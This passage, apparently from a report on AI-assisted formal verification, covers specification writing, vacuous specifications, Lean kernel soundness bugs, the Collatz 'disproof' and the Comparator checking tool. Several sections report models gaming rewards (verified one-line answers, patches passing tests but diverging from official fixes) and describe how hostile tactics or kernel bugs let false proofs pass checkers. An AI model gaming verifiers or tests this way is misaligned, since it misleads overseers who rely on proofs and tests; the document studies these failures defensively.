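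Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 85.0% of the issues according to the hidden tests. AI auditors then looked for inputs on which its fixes behaved differently from the official ones, and found such inputs for 134 (32%) of the 425 fixes that had passed. Some of these differences may be harmless, because an issue does not always specify the right behaviour for every input. Even so, the hidden tests evidently left much of the behaviour unchecked.

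Asking Claude to write its own specification and verify its solution did not help. It resolved between 83.8% and 85.6% of the issues, depending on the verification tool. With the benchmark's specification, it resolved 95.1% on average. Part of that gain came from learning where the error was, since Claude resolved 88.2% when told only which functions and files to change. The pipeline that wrote the specifications also had access to the official correction, so they contained information that a programmer with a new issue would not have.

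When Claude wrote specifications from the issue alone, 56% passed an audit. Most of the rest accurately described some functions but omitted others that the fix also had to change. Code can be proved to meet such a specification without resolving the issue.

Writing verified code is a very different task once the specification exists. When Ma and colleagues trained a model against a verifier, its success at writing the verified program on held-out SWE-Proof tasks rose from 56.3% to 100%. In a harder version, the model also had to correct the project's Python code. After further training, it produced a complete proof for 88.1% of the issues, but only 72.5% of its Python corrections passed the hidden tests. Training largely solved the problem of meeting a given specification but did not ensure that the software people actually run was correct.

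### lean-zip

Some existing software comes with a clear idea of what it should do. zlib is a widely used library for compressing data, and its most basic requirement is that decompression restores the original. In early 2026 Kim Morrison, an engineer at the organisation that develops Lean, had Claude convert zlib from C to Lean with little human guidance. The result is called lean-zip. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* describes four steps:

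1. Claude wrote a readable Lean version of the compression format, including DEFLATE, the algorithm at its core.
2. The Lean version passed zlib's existing tests.
3. Claude stated the important properties as theorems and proved them.
4. Claude began to write a faster version and prove it equivalent to the readable one. This step was unfinished when de Moura described the project.

In simplified notation, the main theorem that de Moura presents is:

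```
for all data (bytes) and level (0 to 255),
    if size(data) < 1024³
    then decompress(compress(data, level)) = ok(data)
```

In the first line, `data` can be any sequence of bytes, and `level` can be any whole number from 0 to 255. `level` is the compression level, which sets how much work the program does to make the result small. The second line is a precondition: the data must be smaller than 1,073,741,824 bytes, or one gibibyte. The last line concludes that compressing the data at that level and decompressing the result returns `ok(data)`, which means that the program reports success and returns exactly the original bytes.

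The size limit comes from the proof, not from the compression format. Functions in proofs generally have to terminate, and a common way to guarantee this is to give a function "fuel", a counter that decreases with each step and stops the function when it reaches zero. De Moura explains that the limit bounds the fuel in Claude's proof. Claude chose a number large enough to complete the proof, whereas a human engineer would probably have removed the limit.

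A June presentation from Lean (2026) gives a newer version of the theorem. The decompressor takes an additional argument, `maxOutputSize`, and the theorem assumes that the data is no larger than this maximum. The caller can choose any maximum, so the theorem no longer has a fixed limit. The maximum can also stop a small malicious file from expanding until the computer runs out of memory.

The theorem does not prove that the compressed data is smaller, or that other programs can read it. A pair of functions that returned their input unchanged would satisfy the same equation. The evidence that lean-zip is compatible with zlib comes from the tests in the second step. The project also had no theorems about the part that reads ZIP archives, where automated testing later found a crash (kirancodes.me, *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*).

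The theorem was not new in kind either. In a doctoral thesis, Senjak (2018) wrote a DEFLATE compressor in Rocq and proved that decompression reverses it, apparently for the first time. lean-zip was new because a general-purpose AI system did nearly all the work. Others have since used AI in similar ways. ImperialViolet (2026) describes writing a decompressor for Zstandard, a newer format, in Lean, with language models automating the proofs. People normally have to spend time repairing a program's proofs when the program changes, and the essay suggests that this may matter much less if models can do the repairs. *Lean for AI, AI for Lean* (de Moura, 2026) describes ten agents building a small programming language in a weekend, with 52 theorems and five proved optimisations, without de Moura writing any of the code.

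### Proving a fast program equal to a simple one

lean-zip's fourth step avoids much of the difficulty of writing specifications. De Moura points out that a slow program can serve as the specification if it is simple enough to be obviously correct. An AI system then writes a fast program and proves that the two always return the same result.

Ye, Ghai and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on a larger scale in *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software*. An agent receives a function f and must produce a faster function f′ and a Lean proof that f(x) = f′(x) for every x. Tests are a poor substitute for such a proof, because an agent can gain speed by leaving out work that the tests do not check. Ye and colleagues cite an audit that found errors in 39.5% of the GPU programs accepted by one test-based optimisation system.

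One of their examples is finding the length of the longest increasing sequence that remains after deleting some numbers from a list. For 2, 5, 3, 7 the answer is 3, because deleting 3 leaves 2, 5, 7. The simple program tries both keeping and skipping each number. For 40 numbers in increasing order, that is 2⁴⁰ combinations, or about a trillion.

The agent's version works backwards through the list and records the length of the longest increasing sequence that starts at each number:

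| Number | Later numbers that are larger | Longest sequence from here |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | none | 1 |
| 3 | 7 | 2 |
| 5 | 7 | 2 |
| 2 | 3, 5, 7 | 3 |

Each number's entry is one more than the largest entry of any later number that is greater. For 40 numbers, this takes about 800 comparisons. In the researchers' measurements, the new version was more than 4,000 times faster.

The proof is difficult because the simple program keeps track of the remaining list and the last number it kept, while the fast one looks up entries in a table. The agent connected them with a more general lemma: for every remaining part of the list and every possible previous number, the table gives the same answer as the simple program. This lemma can be proved by induction on the list, and the theorem follows.

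Ye and colleagues gave an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol the 189 reference programs from VERINA. The agent found faster versions of 156 of them and proved each one equal to the original. The median speed-up across all 189 programs was 12%, but replacing long sums with formulas made a few programs many thousands of times faster.

Agents also translated existing applications from C, C++, Go and Rust into Lean. In 17 of these applications, agents wrote 92 faster functions and proved each one equal to the function it replaced. The new functions typically ran 40% faster, but whole applications ran only about 12% faster because they spent much of their time in other code. The improved Lean applications were still about seven times slower on average than the original programs, and ran faster in only three of 51 trials.

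The proofs also compare each new function only with the Lean translation, so an agent can prove that its optimisation changed nothing even if the translation already differed from the original program. Across the 40 applications that the agents translated, the Lean versions passed 87.7% of the tests that the originals had passed.

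## Writing down what the program should do

In the SWE-Proof experiments, models had more trouble writing a specification for a software issue than meeting one. A verifier cannot help with this, because it checks the code only against the specification, not against the original request.

### A sorting program that returns nothing

Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, give the example of a request to sort a list. An obvious first specification requires the output to be in increasing order:

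```
sort(a) returns b
    ensures for every i and j, 0 ≤ i < j < length(b) ⇒ b[i] ≤ b[j]
```

A program that ignores a and always returns the empty list meets this specification. The empty list has no two positions to compare, so nothing in it can be out of order. To close the gap, the specification must also require the output to be a rearrangement of the input. If count(v, a) is the number of times v occurs in a, the second postcondition is:

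```
    ensures for every v, count(v, b) = count(v, a)
```

For the input [3, 1, 3], here is how four possible outputs fare:

| Output | In order? | Rearrangement of the input? |
|---|---|---|
| [] | Yes | No, all three numbers are missing |
| [1, 3] | Yes | No, one 3 is missing |
| [3, 1, 3] | No | Yes |
| [1, 3, 3] | Yes | Yes |

The counting matters because a condition requiring only that both lists contain the same values would accept [1, 3]. For any list of numbers, a program can meet both postconditions only by returning the sorted list.

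### A precondition that no input satisfies

A bad precondition can make a proof worthless even if the postcondition is perfect. Suppose a function should work only on lists whose first number is the largest, and its author writes:

```
    requires length(a) > 0
    requires for every i, 0 ≤ i < length(a) ⇒ a[i] < a[0]
```

The range of i includes 0, so the second line requires a[0] < a[0], which is impossible. The author should have written ≤. Every verification condition for this function begins with "if the precondition holds", and since it never holds, the conditions are all true. The verifier would accept a one-line program that returns 0, with any postcondition, even 0 = 1.

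Specifications like this are *vacuous*. Satisfying them reveals little about the program, because they are too weak or their preconditions are impossible to meet. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes both kinds with one formula. A specification allows input x to produce output y if Pre(x) ⇒ Post(x, y). This implication is true for every x and y if the precondition is always false or the postcondition is always true.

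If no input can satisfy a function's precondition, verification fails when other verified code calls the function, because the caller must prove the precondition. This won't expose the error in a function that only users call, but a developer can check for it by having the solver search for an input that satisfies the precondition. If the solver returns "unsat", no such input exists.

This mistake is common in automatically generated specifications. Houdini, a tool that predates language models, generates many candidate annotations from templates and deletes those that the verifier refutes. The verifier never refutes a precondition, so contradictory ones remain. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) found that 90.7% of Houdini's verified specifications that had a postcondition also had a precondition that excluded every valid input. Houdini ranked first in the comparison when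 tools were judged only by whether the verifier accepted their specifications.

### Training against weak specifications

A programmer who receives a vacuous specification may notice and ask what the client meant, but reinforcement learning rewards a model for whatever the verifier accepts. For example, in an MIT master's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained an open seven-billion-parameter model to write Dafny programs for specifications from programming exercises. The average reward on held-out tasks rose from 2.2% to 58.1%.

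Tan then read the model's answers to five held-out tasks at successive stages of training. Many of the verified answers were only a line or two long. In simplified notation, this is the model's complete solution to an exercise called Cowbell Packing:

```
solve(n, k, L) returns result
    requires ValidInput(n, k, L)
    ensures  result ≥ 0

    result := 0
```

The only postcondition is that the result must not be negative, so returning 0 earns the full reward. In other tasks, the specification contained the solution. One included a function that calculated the required area as a·b − a − b + 1, and the model called it. That answer is correct and would satisfy a user, but rewarding it teaches the model nothing about finding algorithms. Tan also found that partial credit for code that compiled led the model towards templates that compiled but did not verify.

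The model did not alter the specification or assume what it should have proved, so the penalties that Ma and colleagues use against cheating would not have applied.

Tan tried to fix this by filtering the specifications. Claude Opus 4.5 rated 2,334 Dafny tasks from the vericoding benchmark for difficulty, for how faithfully the specification matched the informal task, and for how much of the solution it revealed. Only 1,149 passed. When Tan trained on these, the reward on held-out tasks peaked at 24.7% and then fell to 9.7%. The filter had also removed the easiest tasks, so the drop from 58.1% does not measure how much of the earlier reward came from weak specifications. In a later experiment, a larger model reached 31.1% when it could make up to four attempts and see the verifier's error messages between them. Since half the tasks failed the filter, some of the benchmark's published successes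 may also have been easier than they look.

Weak tests cause the same problem, and stronger models exploit them more. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) describes an experiment in which models tried to write patches that pass a task's tests but behave differently from the official solution. Claude Sonnet 4 managed this for 22.4% of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 for 57.8%. Stronger models may well get better at exploiting gaps in formal specifications too.

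Filtering throws away data. When a model is learning to write specifications for existing code, training can instead reward it for precision. Huang and colleagues run the code on an input and then change the output to produce wrong ones. For a function that returns the largest number in a list, the input [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] gives 5, and the wrong outputs include 3, 14 and 100. The postcondition "true" rules out none of these, and "the result is at least as large as every element" rules out only 3. Adding "the result is an element of the list" rules out all three and earns a higher reward. On programs unlike those in training, this method raised the rate of successful verification by about half, compared with training the model to imitate finished examples. The method relies on the existing code being right, because if the code has a bug, the reward treats the buggy output as correct.

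### How well models write specifications

Few programs come with a formal specification, so AI systems may have to write most specifications. Machine translation of informal language into formal statements is called *autoformalisation*. It is risky when one model writes the specification, the code and the proof because, as Ma and colleagues point out, the proof then shows only that the code meets whatever specification the model wrote.

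*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models translate 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site, into Verus specifications. The paper illustrates the possible errors with a simple problem: given a sorted list and a number k, return the first position of k, or −1 if k does not occur.

| Error | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition too strict | Each number must be larger than the one before | A program that fails on lists with repeated numbers passes |
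| Precondition too loose | Unsorted lists are allowed | The verifier rejects a correct program that relies on the order |
| Postcondition too strict | The answer −1 is not allowed | The verifier rejects a correct program |
| Postcondition too loose | Any position of k will do | A program that returns a later position passes |

The second and third errors at least cause a proof to fail, which prompts someone to look for the reason, but the first and fourth let a wrong program through without warning.

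To detect all four, Agarwal and colleagues test each specification on valid and invalid inputs and on right and wrong answers, using an average of more than 200 hidden cases per problem. Many of these cases come from Codeforces "hacks", inputs that competitors design to break one another's programs. The precondition should exclude any hack that the site rejects as invalid. If a valid hack makes a program give a wrong answer, the postcondition should reject that answer. Verus normally cannot run specifications, so the researchers extended it to turn them into executable Rust code.

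Each model had 75 minutes and $2.50 per problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a specification that passed every test for 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex for 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 for 51.1%. Three open models scored between 21.5% and 25.5%, often because their specifications did not compile. GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 77% if the tests had left out invalid inputs and wrong answers, which means many of its specifications were too loose to reject them.

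Models could often solve problems that they specified wrongly. Agarwal and colleagues found that GPT-5.3-Codex could solve 153 of 187 problems in Python after writing faulty specifications for them. When asked to review 191 of its own specifications that compiled but had failed a test, the model approved 49.

These problems are easier to specify than most software, because competition organisers state exactly which inputs are valid and which outputs are right. The notation also causes difficulties. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) reports that on simple tasks in Rocq, the main failure was invalid syntax. Only 78% of the specifications by Gemini 3 Pro Preview and 67% of those by GPT-5 were valid Rocq. Results for TLA⁺, a language for describing whole systems, look much worse. *TLA+-Bench* (2026) reports that only 19 of 100 systems received a fully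 correct specification from any of the tested models. However, 64% of the failures by the three strongest models came from using names other than those the test expected, so these failures are weak evidence of whether the models had understood the system.

Misu and colleagues studied a different task, in which the model already has the code and must describe what it does. They collected 14,936 specifications of Java methods that a verifier had accepted. Houdini and another older tool wrote about 5% of them, and six language models, most of them well over a year old, wrote the rest. One specification describes a method that swaps the case of letters. Its postcondition requires only that a lower-case letter becomes some upper-case letter, so turning "a" into "Q" would satisfy it.

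Spec-Harness scores each specification on four measures, one for each error in the table. For example, it changes a correct output slightly and checks whether the postcondition rejects the result. Only 35.6% of the verified specifications accepted at least three quarters of the correct outputs and rejected at least three quarters of the wrong ones. Another 25.7% scored zero on all four measures under the study's rules, because they had no postcondition or the model had changed the code. In one configuration, all 255 verified answers were the original program with no annotations.

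The scores are approximate. Two human raters agreed with the 75% standard on 67 of 100 specifications. The scores are still useful as feedback. When the coding agent Codex could consult them while working, it wrote adequate specifications for 75% of the methods in one collection, up from 60%, and for 41% in a harder one, up from 25%. Claude Code improved less and verified fewer specifications overall, since a stronger postcondition is harder to prove.

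### Testing the specification

Spec-Harness and Verus-SpecGym both run specifications on examples, which developers can do before they have any code. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives an example of a flaw this can reveal. GPT-4 wrote a Dafny specification for a function that finds the elements common to two lists. The specification required that every element of the result occur in both lists and that the result contain no duplicates. Human experts had rated it "strong", but an automated test showed that the empty list always satisfies it. The specification should have required that an element be in the result *if and only if* it occurs in both lists.

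Another method is to introduce a fault into a verified program. If the proof still succeeds, the specification may be too weak to rule the fault out. Amaral, Mendes and Campos (2025) show this in *MutDafny* with the same common-elements function. Deleting the "if" block that adds elements to the result makes the program return an empty list every time, and Dafny still accepts it. Their tool makes 40 kinds of small change, such as replacing + with − or deleting a statement. They applied it to 794 Dafny programs, examined 284 of the altered versions that still verified, and found five weak specifications.

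Most of the survivors were therefore false alarms or inconclusive, partly because some changes don't affect what a program does. A failed proof also doesn't always mean that the postcondition caught a fault. Misu and colleagues examined a similar score for Java and found that only 27% of the faults counted as detected had violated the postcondition. In the other cases the verifier had timed out or failed for some other reason.

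### Comparing code, annotations and prose

Examples and altered programs can show that a specification is too weak, but someone still has to compare it with what the user asked for. Clover, a system built with GPT-4 (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023), compares three descriptions of the same program: the code, its formal annotations and an explanation in ordinary language. It checks each pair in both directions, making six checks in total. Dafny checks that the code satisfies the annotations. In each of the other five, GPT-4 reconstructs one description from another alone, and Clover compares the result with the original. For example, GPT-4 writes new code from the annotations, and if this code behaves differently from the original, the annotations probably left something out.

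Sun and colleagues tested Clover on 60 textbook programs and 240 faulty variants, all of which Dafny accepted. With up to ten attempts at each check, Clover accepted 52 of the 60 correct programs and none of the faulty ones. In 60 of the variants, the researchers had weakened only the annotations. Writing new code from the annotations exposed only 16 of these, presumably because GPT-4 often guessed what the program was meant to do. Writing new annotations from the prose, and asking Dafny to prove them equivalent to the old ones, exposed all 60. Clover also found six errors in a collection of 50 handwritten programs.

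Clover requires prose precise enough to determine a single output for every input. It also tests only whether the three descriptions agree, and they may agree even if a model wrote all three from the same misreading of the request.

*claimcheck* checks whether a formal specification matches the original request. One model translates the specification into English without seeing the request, and another compares the translation with the request. This separation is meant to prevent a model that has just read "sort a list" from misreading the specification as one for sorting. In one test, the request was to remove the first element of an array, but the specification required the result to equal a[0..length − 1]. The first model correctly described this as everything except the last element, and the second model reported the mismatch.

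Amster and colleagues compared this method with a single model that saw both texts and had the same guidance. On Dafny specifications, success rates on matching and mismatched pairs averaged 93.1% for *claimcheck* and 88.9% for the single model. When the judge also saw the formal specification, the advantage shrank to within a point for the strongest judge, so better models may not need the separate translation.

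### A slow program as the specification

People can also avoid logical notation by using a simple program as the specification. Lean-zip and the work on verified optimisation both do this. For sorting, the program could insert each number in turn into its place among those already sorted. Anyone can run it, and they would notice on the first try if it returned an empty list. According to Tan, Amazon tests the production code of Cedar, its language for access rules, against a specification written in Lean.

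Models can write such programs from informal descriptions. In *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026), a model reads the description of a coding task, but not its tests, and writes a Lean program that behaves as described. Lean then checks whether the tests contradict this program. The researchers altered tests in SWE-bench tasks so that they conflicted with the descriptions. The best model detected 72.8% of these conflicts, and another model produced a formal proof of the conflict in 51.1% of cases. A manual audit judged 52 of 60 such proofs faithful to the original task. In the other eight, Lean proved a conflict between formal versions that misrepresented the description or the tests.

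A simple program used as a specification can also be too specific. If several people in a list share a surname, a request to sort by surname doesn't specify their order, but the simple program always produces one particular order. A faster program that orders them differently would be just as good, yet nobody could prove the two programs equivalent.

### Asking the user

Lahiri argues that only the user can ultimately judge whether a specification is right. A request to "remove duplicates" from [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] could mean keeping one 2, which gives [1, 2, 3, 4], or removing every number that occurs more than once, which gives [1, 3, 4]. No proof can show which one the user meant. Lahiri calls turning such requests into checkable specifications *intent formalisation*.

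TiCoder, a tool that Lahiri helped develop, generates several programs from a user's request, looks for inputs on which their outputs differ, and asks the user whether a particular output is right. Each answer eliminates some of the programs. For "find the shared elements from two lists", it might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. A user who answers no has decided, without reading a formula, that the result should not contain duplicates. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written programs that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder.

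The study was small and used short benchmark problems. For large programs, generating enough alternatives takes a lot of computation. TiCoder also needs the alternatives to differ, because if all the programs share the same misunderstanding, their outputs agree and there is nothing to ask about.

### When nobody has decided what the software should do

TiCoder's users could answer because they knew what they wanted, but most organisations have never decided exactly what their software should do. An online shop may have no rule for a customer who returns one item from a discounted set, apart from whatever the code happens to do. To write a full specification, the shop would have to settle thousands of such questions, and revisit them whenever the business changed. If most organisations are in this position, making proofs easier to produce would make little difference to most software, because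 there would be nothing definite to prove.

This is a strong objection to specifying everything, but a proof can cover less. Memory safety means, among other things, that a program never reads outside the memory it is allowed to use. For each access to a[i], the verifier has to prove 0 ≤ i < length(a), a condition it can generate from the code without any rules about discounts. It can also generate the conditions that rule out division by zero and numeric overflow. An organisation can then add the few rules it is sure about, for example that a transfer between two accounts never changes their combined balance.

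Even incomplete specifications help find errors in ordinary software. Lahiri reports that postconditions written by language models caught one in eight of the real bugs in a collection of large Java projects. The postconditions were ordinary run-time checks, so they required no proofs. Some software, by contrast, has a detailed public definition. The system 3DGen turned the standards for 20 network formats into formal specifications and generated verified code for reading those formats.

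A program can satisfy partial properties and still be wrong. For example, a sorting program that always returns an empty list never reads outside its memory, never overflows and always finishes. Partial properties are most valuable when a violation would be serious and programmers can define it exactly. They can define memory errors this way, but so far not harm in the physical world.

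## What still has to be trusted after the proof is accepted

A proof that code meets the right specification still depends on many things that nobody has proved. The *trusted computing base* is everything that must work correctly for a proved guarantee to hold in practice. For a program verified in Lean, it extends from the wording of the theorem down to the processor:

| Layer | What must be right | What happens otherwise |
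|---|---|---|
| Statement | The theorem and its definitions express what people want | The program provably does the wrong thing |
| Axioms | The assumptions do not contradict one another | Every statement has a proof, including the false ones |
| Checker | It accepts only valid proofs | A false theorem passes |
| Translation from source code | The formal version behaves like the original | The proof is about a different program |
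| Compiler | The machine code does what the source code means | A correct program becomes a faulty one |
| Runtime | The code supplied with the language, for example to allocate memory, works | Proved code crashes or overwrites memory |
| Operating system | Files, memory and network connections behave as the proof assumes | Data disappear, or another program changes them |
| Hardware | The processor and memory follow their published description | Any calculation can go wrong |

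The last four layers affect both the checker and the program it verifies, because the checker is also a program that is compiled and run on a computer. A fault in any of these layers can make the checker accept a false proof, or make a correctly proved program misbehave years later.

Further proofs can reduce what has to be trusted. Extending the seL4 proof to machine code removed the need to trust the C compiler. Researchers in Texas had gone further around 1990, when they verified a small compiler, an assembler and the design of the microprocessor that ran the resulting code. They still had to trust their specifications, their proof checker and the physical chip.

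### What a bug in the checker allows

If a checker accepts one contradiction, it can be made to accept any statement. Lean has a proposition called `False`, which should have no proof and which provably implies every statement. Anyone who gets the kernel to accept a proof of `False` can therefore "prove" that a faulty program is correct.

AI systems have turned out to be good at finding soundness bugs in proof assistants. In early 2026 a researcher using Claude found seven in Rocq, the proof assistant used to verify CompCert. Patrick Hulin found one in Lean's kernel with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean's release notes (2026) record the fix on 22 July.

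A soundness bug does not make existing theorems false. Users can run old proofs through the repaired checker, and any proof that still passes did not depend on the bug. Users are also unlikely to trigger these bugs by accident. According to Lean's September release notes, three bugs that OpenAI reported over the summer all required deliberately constructed input.

Lean's documentation distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are meant to trick the system. Reinforcement learning blurs this distinction, because a model rewarded for every accepted proof has the same incentive as an attacker to exploit a kernel bug, even if nobody intended any deception.

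### The Collatz "disproof"

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, gives 6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the conjecture in Lean, produced with AI assistance. It contained no placeholders, and Lean accepted it.

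According to the Lean developers' postmortem, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the cause was a missing check. When a user defines a new data type, the kernel builds auxiliary definitions from it. For some types, this step dropped part of what the user had written, and the kernel never checked that part. A meaningless expression there could lead to a proof of `False`. Lean's front end, which processes ordinary source code, does check it, so the definition used in the disproof had to reach the kernel by another route. The mistake was in the kernel's code, not in Lean's logic.

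On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` and reported the bug. The developers had a fix an hour later. They released it the same day in version 4.32.2 (Lean release notes, 2026).

The disproof had also passed a second checker, Chris Bailey's nanoda, an independent kernel for Lean written in Rust. Nanoda did examine the part that Lean's kernel skipped, but it had an unrelated flaw. It did not verify a name in one kind of expression, and the disproof had an expression of that kind in the skipped part. Jeremy Chen had already reported this flaw, and Bailey's project had fixed it a week before the report about Lean, so only an out-of-date copy of nanoda accepted the disproof.

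Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggests that both bugs were found in the same month because models had become strong enough to find them.

The disproof did not mislead people for long. According to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, an essay by two specialists in formal methods, anyone who reviewed the disproof, including Claude, could tell that it was a cheat. According to the essay, Kumar had used it to draw attention to a new company. The company's work relies on Candle, a proof checker with a proof of its own correctness.

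### Checking a proof away from the code that built it

The simplest defence is to ban placeholders and new axioms. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, and this list also reveals whether the proof still contains the placeholder `sorry`. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs at most three axioms. One makes equivalent propositions equal, one allows a choice of element from any non-empty type, and one governs types built by treating related elements as equal. Any other entry in the list needs an explanation. This check stops crude cheating, but it can miss a proof that exploits a kernel bug, because such a proof needs no extra axiom.

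A malicious submission can also attack the checking process. A Lean tactic is a program that runs in the same process as the kernel. A hostile tactic can tamper with the data the kernel uses, change the notation so that the theorem no longer means what it appears to mean, or write to the disk and alter Lean itself. Exploiting Hulin's bug required a hostile program of this kind, which, according to the release notes, already had more direct ways to cheat.

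For proofs that may be malicious, Lean's documentation recommends a tool called Comparator. Its examples of high-risk situations include prize competitions and "unaligned AI". The check has four stages:

1. Someone trustworthy writes the statement of the theorem in a separate file.
2. Comparator builds the submitted proof in a *sandbox*, an enclosed environment meant to keep the submitted code away from the rest of the computer.
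3. It exports the finished proof as a data file, which contains definitions and proof terms but no code that can run.
4. Outside the sandbox, Lean's kernel checks the exported proof from the beginning, with an external checker if the user wants one. Comparator also compares the result with the trusted statement and checks the axioms.

This procedure has its own trusted computing base. According to Comparator's instructions, the check is reliable only if the submitted code cannot escape from the sandbox and the user has not already compiled it elsewhere, because it might then have altered the trusted statement. Lean's kernel must also be correct or, if the user switches nanoda on, at least one of the two kernels must be.

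Replaying the proof elsewhere defeats tampering but does not catch mistakes in the kernel's own rules. Lean's notes (2026) on version 4.33.0, released on 10 August, list five definite soundness bugs. Two of them, including the Collatz bug, could also get past Comparator if the user had not added an external checker.

### When a second checker helps

Suppose each of two checkers wrongly accepts one invalid proof in a thousand. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will accept only one in a million, but if they have the same bugs, both will still accept one in a thousand. The checker lean4lean comes close to the second case because its author derived it directly from the official kernel. According to Lean's page about it, lean4lean is "not really an independent implementation", and it shared the Collatz bug.

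This calculation assumes that invalid proofs are accidents, but the Collatz disproof was deliberate. It combined two different bugs, one in each checker. Lean's kernel ignored one place in the proof, so the proof's maker could put whatever would defeat nanoda there. The postmortem concludes that independent checking still works as long as users keep both programs current, because the attack required a bug in each. A second checker makes an attack harder, but Comparator assumes that one of the two kernels is correct. That assumption was false until nanoda's flaw was repaired, and nobody relying on it at the time could have known.

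Later bugs give a better idea of how often a second checker helps. In August, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported three more ways to prove `False`, found with help from OpenAI's internal models. Lean's notes (2026) on version 4.33.1 describe them and a problem in GMP, the library Lean uses for arithmetic on very large numbers.

| Flaw | Would another checker have caught it? |
|---|---|
| The kernel's answer to a question could depend on which questions it had answered before | Yes, nanoda rejected both known exploits |
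| The kernel did not reject certain expressions whose type it could not fully work out | No, nanoda also accepted the false proof, though lean4lean probably would not have |
| A counter in Lean's runtime could overflow and corrupt the kernel's memory, on machines with at least 18 GB free | Yes, if the checker did not run on Lean's runtime, as nanoda does not |
| Old versions of GMP could give wrong results in rare cases | Yes, if the checker did not use GMP |

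The second row shows that programmers can make the same mistake without sharing any code. One possible reason is that Lean has no complete written specification. Breitner (2026) noted in *Lean Kernel Arena* that people writing new checkers have little guidance except the behaviour of the official kernel. If they imitate that behaviour in an unusual case, they may reproduce a bug. The third and fourth rows show why it is useful for two checkers to use different programming languages and libraries, even if they apply identical rules.

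The Lean Kernel Arena, which Breitner launched in January, tests every checker on the same public set of proofs, some valid and some containing deliberate errors. In February it had five checkers, and the tests had already exposed faults in nanoda and lean4lean. By late November, Lean's results page covered 36 checkers, written in languages including Rust, Haskell and COBOL, though some were variants of one another. Of these, 27 accepted none of the 97 invalid proofs, and the other nine accepted between one and six. The official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean rejected all 97. Rejecting them all is evidence only against mistakes that someone has thought to test for, which did not include the bugs of July and August.

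A proof about the checker could rule out whole classes of bugs. Candle has one, and lean4lean's developers are working towards another, but they have not finished the part about nested data types, where the Collatz bug was. A full soundness proof for Lean's logic also has to assume something stronger than that logic, because Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent logical system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency.

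### A bet on whether a false proof will fool experts

The essay on Lean soundness bugs describes a $256 bet between its authors, Max and Thomas. Max wins if, within a year, someone publishes an AI-generated Lean proof of a seemingly important result, the proof passes Comparator, and experienced Lean programmers take at least 48 hours to discover that it is flawed. The flaw may be an exploit or a subtly wrong statement.

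Max argues that proof checkers are an obvious place to apply reinforcement learning, and that this kind of training regularly produces models that cheat. The essay also says OpenAI may have found some of its Lean bugs because a model in training had exploited them, but gives no evidence for this.

Thomas, who writes and reviews Lean tactics and similar code, also expects more bugs and more cheating, but he doubts that experts looking for a cheat would miss it. The exported proof cannot run code, so they can safely examine it in many ways, and an exploit that gets past the kernel is likely to look odd under some other test. For example, Lean's front end immediately reports an error if someone writes the malformed Collatz definition back out as ordinary source code.

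This is a good reason to expect experts to catch a cheat they suspect, particularly in a short proof. Thomas worries more about a small exploit inside an enormous proof. Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, at 13 million lines, is already too long for anyone to read in full, so people who rely on proofs of that size need automatic tests and a variety of checkers.

### When compiled code differs from its definition

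Even if the kernel has no bugs, the proofs it checks are about a program's definition, while users run machine code. Lean often replaces a function's definition with a separate compiled version for speed, and the two are supposed to give the same results.

Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a case in which a function's compiled code did not match its logical definition. The security company was trying out GPT-5.6 for code review when it found the problem in a function that extracts part of a text. For an extremely distant starting position, the logical definition gave an empty text, but the compiled code returned the whole original. Lean has an optional tactic that runs compiled code and treats the answer as proved, which saves time in long calculations. Using this tactic, Trail of Bits proved that the same piece of text was both empty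 and not empty, and from that contradiction derived Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines.

The kernel had worked correctly. The tactic adds an axiom asserting that the compiled code gave the right answer. Lean lists this axiom among those the proof uses, so anyone who allowed only the three standard axioms would have rejected the proof. Lean's developers removed the last of the discrepancy five days after the report.

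People who run verified programs have no such list. If a Lean program calls a function whose compiled version is wrong, the theorem about the program remains valid and uses only the standard axioms, but the program can give the wrong output.

### 105 million attempts to break lean-zip

lean-zip, the compression library that Claude wrote and verified, has gone through a severe test of this gap between theorem and program. kirancodes.me reports an experiment in *fuzzing*, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs and watching for crashes and memory errors. The experimenter gave a Claude agent a copy of lean-zip without its theorems and documentation, so that it would not learn that the code was verified and give up early.

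Claude ran 16 fuzzers at once for about 19 hours to test lean-zip's compression, decompression and unpacking of several kinds of archive. It also wrote 48 hostile files modelled on known security flaws in zlib. After 105,823,818 runs, it had found no memory fault in lean-zip's own Lean code, but had found two bugs in places that the proofs did not cover.

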